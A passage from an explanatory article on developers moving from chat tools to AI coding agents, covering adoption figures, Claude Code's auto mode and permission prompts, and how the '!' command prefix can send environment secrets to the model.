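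The shift appears in Cyberhaven's workplace data, where the share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from about 20% to 49.5% during 2025 while the use of chat tools began to level off. Some of these assistants mainly complete code as the developer types, so the figures don't show how many people stopped pasting commands. They also don't show why anyone switched, though Sanfilippo's move to Claude Code fits the pattern.

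Once people use an agent, its design can encourage them to step back further. When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, one option is to approve it and switch to auto mode. Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Claude Code already asked such questions in only about 3% of turns in Baumann and colleagues' data, which are mostly from before auto mode became the default.

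Agent tools still have a small version of the loop. In Claude Code and Codex, a user can type an exclamation mark followed by a command, such as `!df -h`, and the tool runs it and adds the output to the conversation. This is useful when the user wants the model to consider specific evidence or would rather do a delicate step themselves.

With the `!` prefix, the person chooses the command and the software sends the output to the model. This saves copying and pasting but removes the chance to edit the output first. Typing `!env`, for example, would send the model every password stored in the environment variables. Someone who wants to check for secrets can run the command in a separate terminal and paste back only what the model needs.
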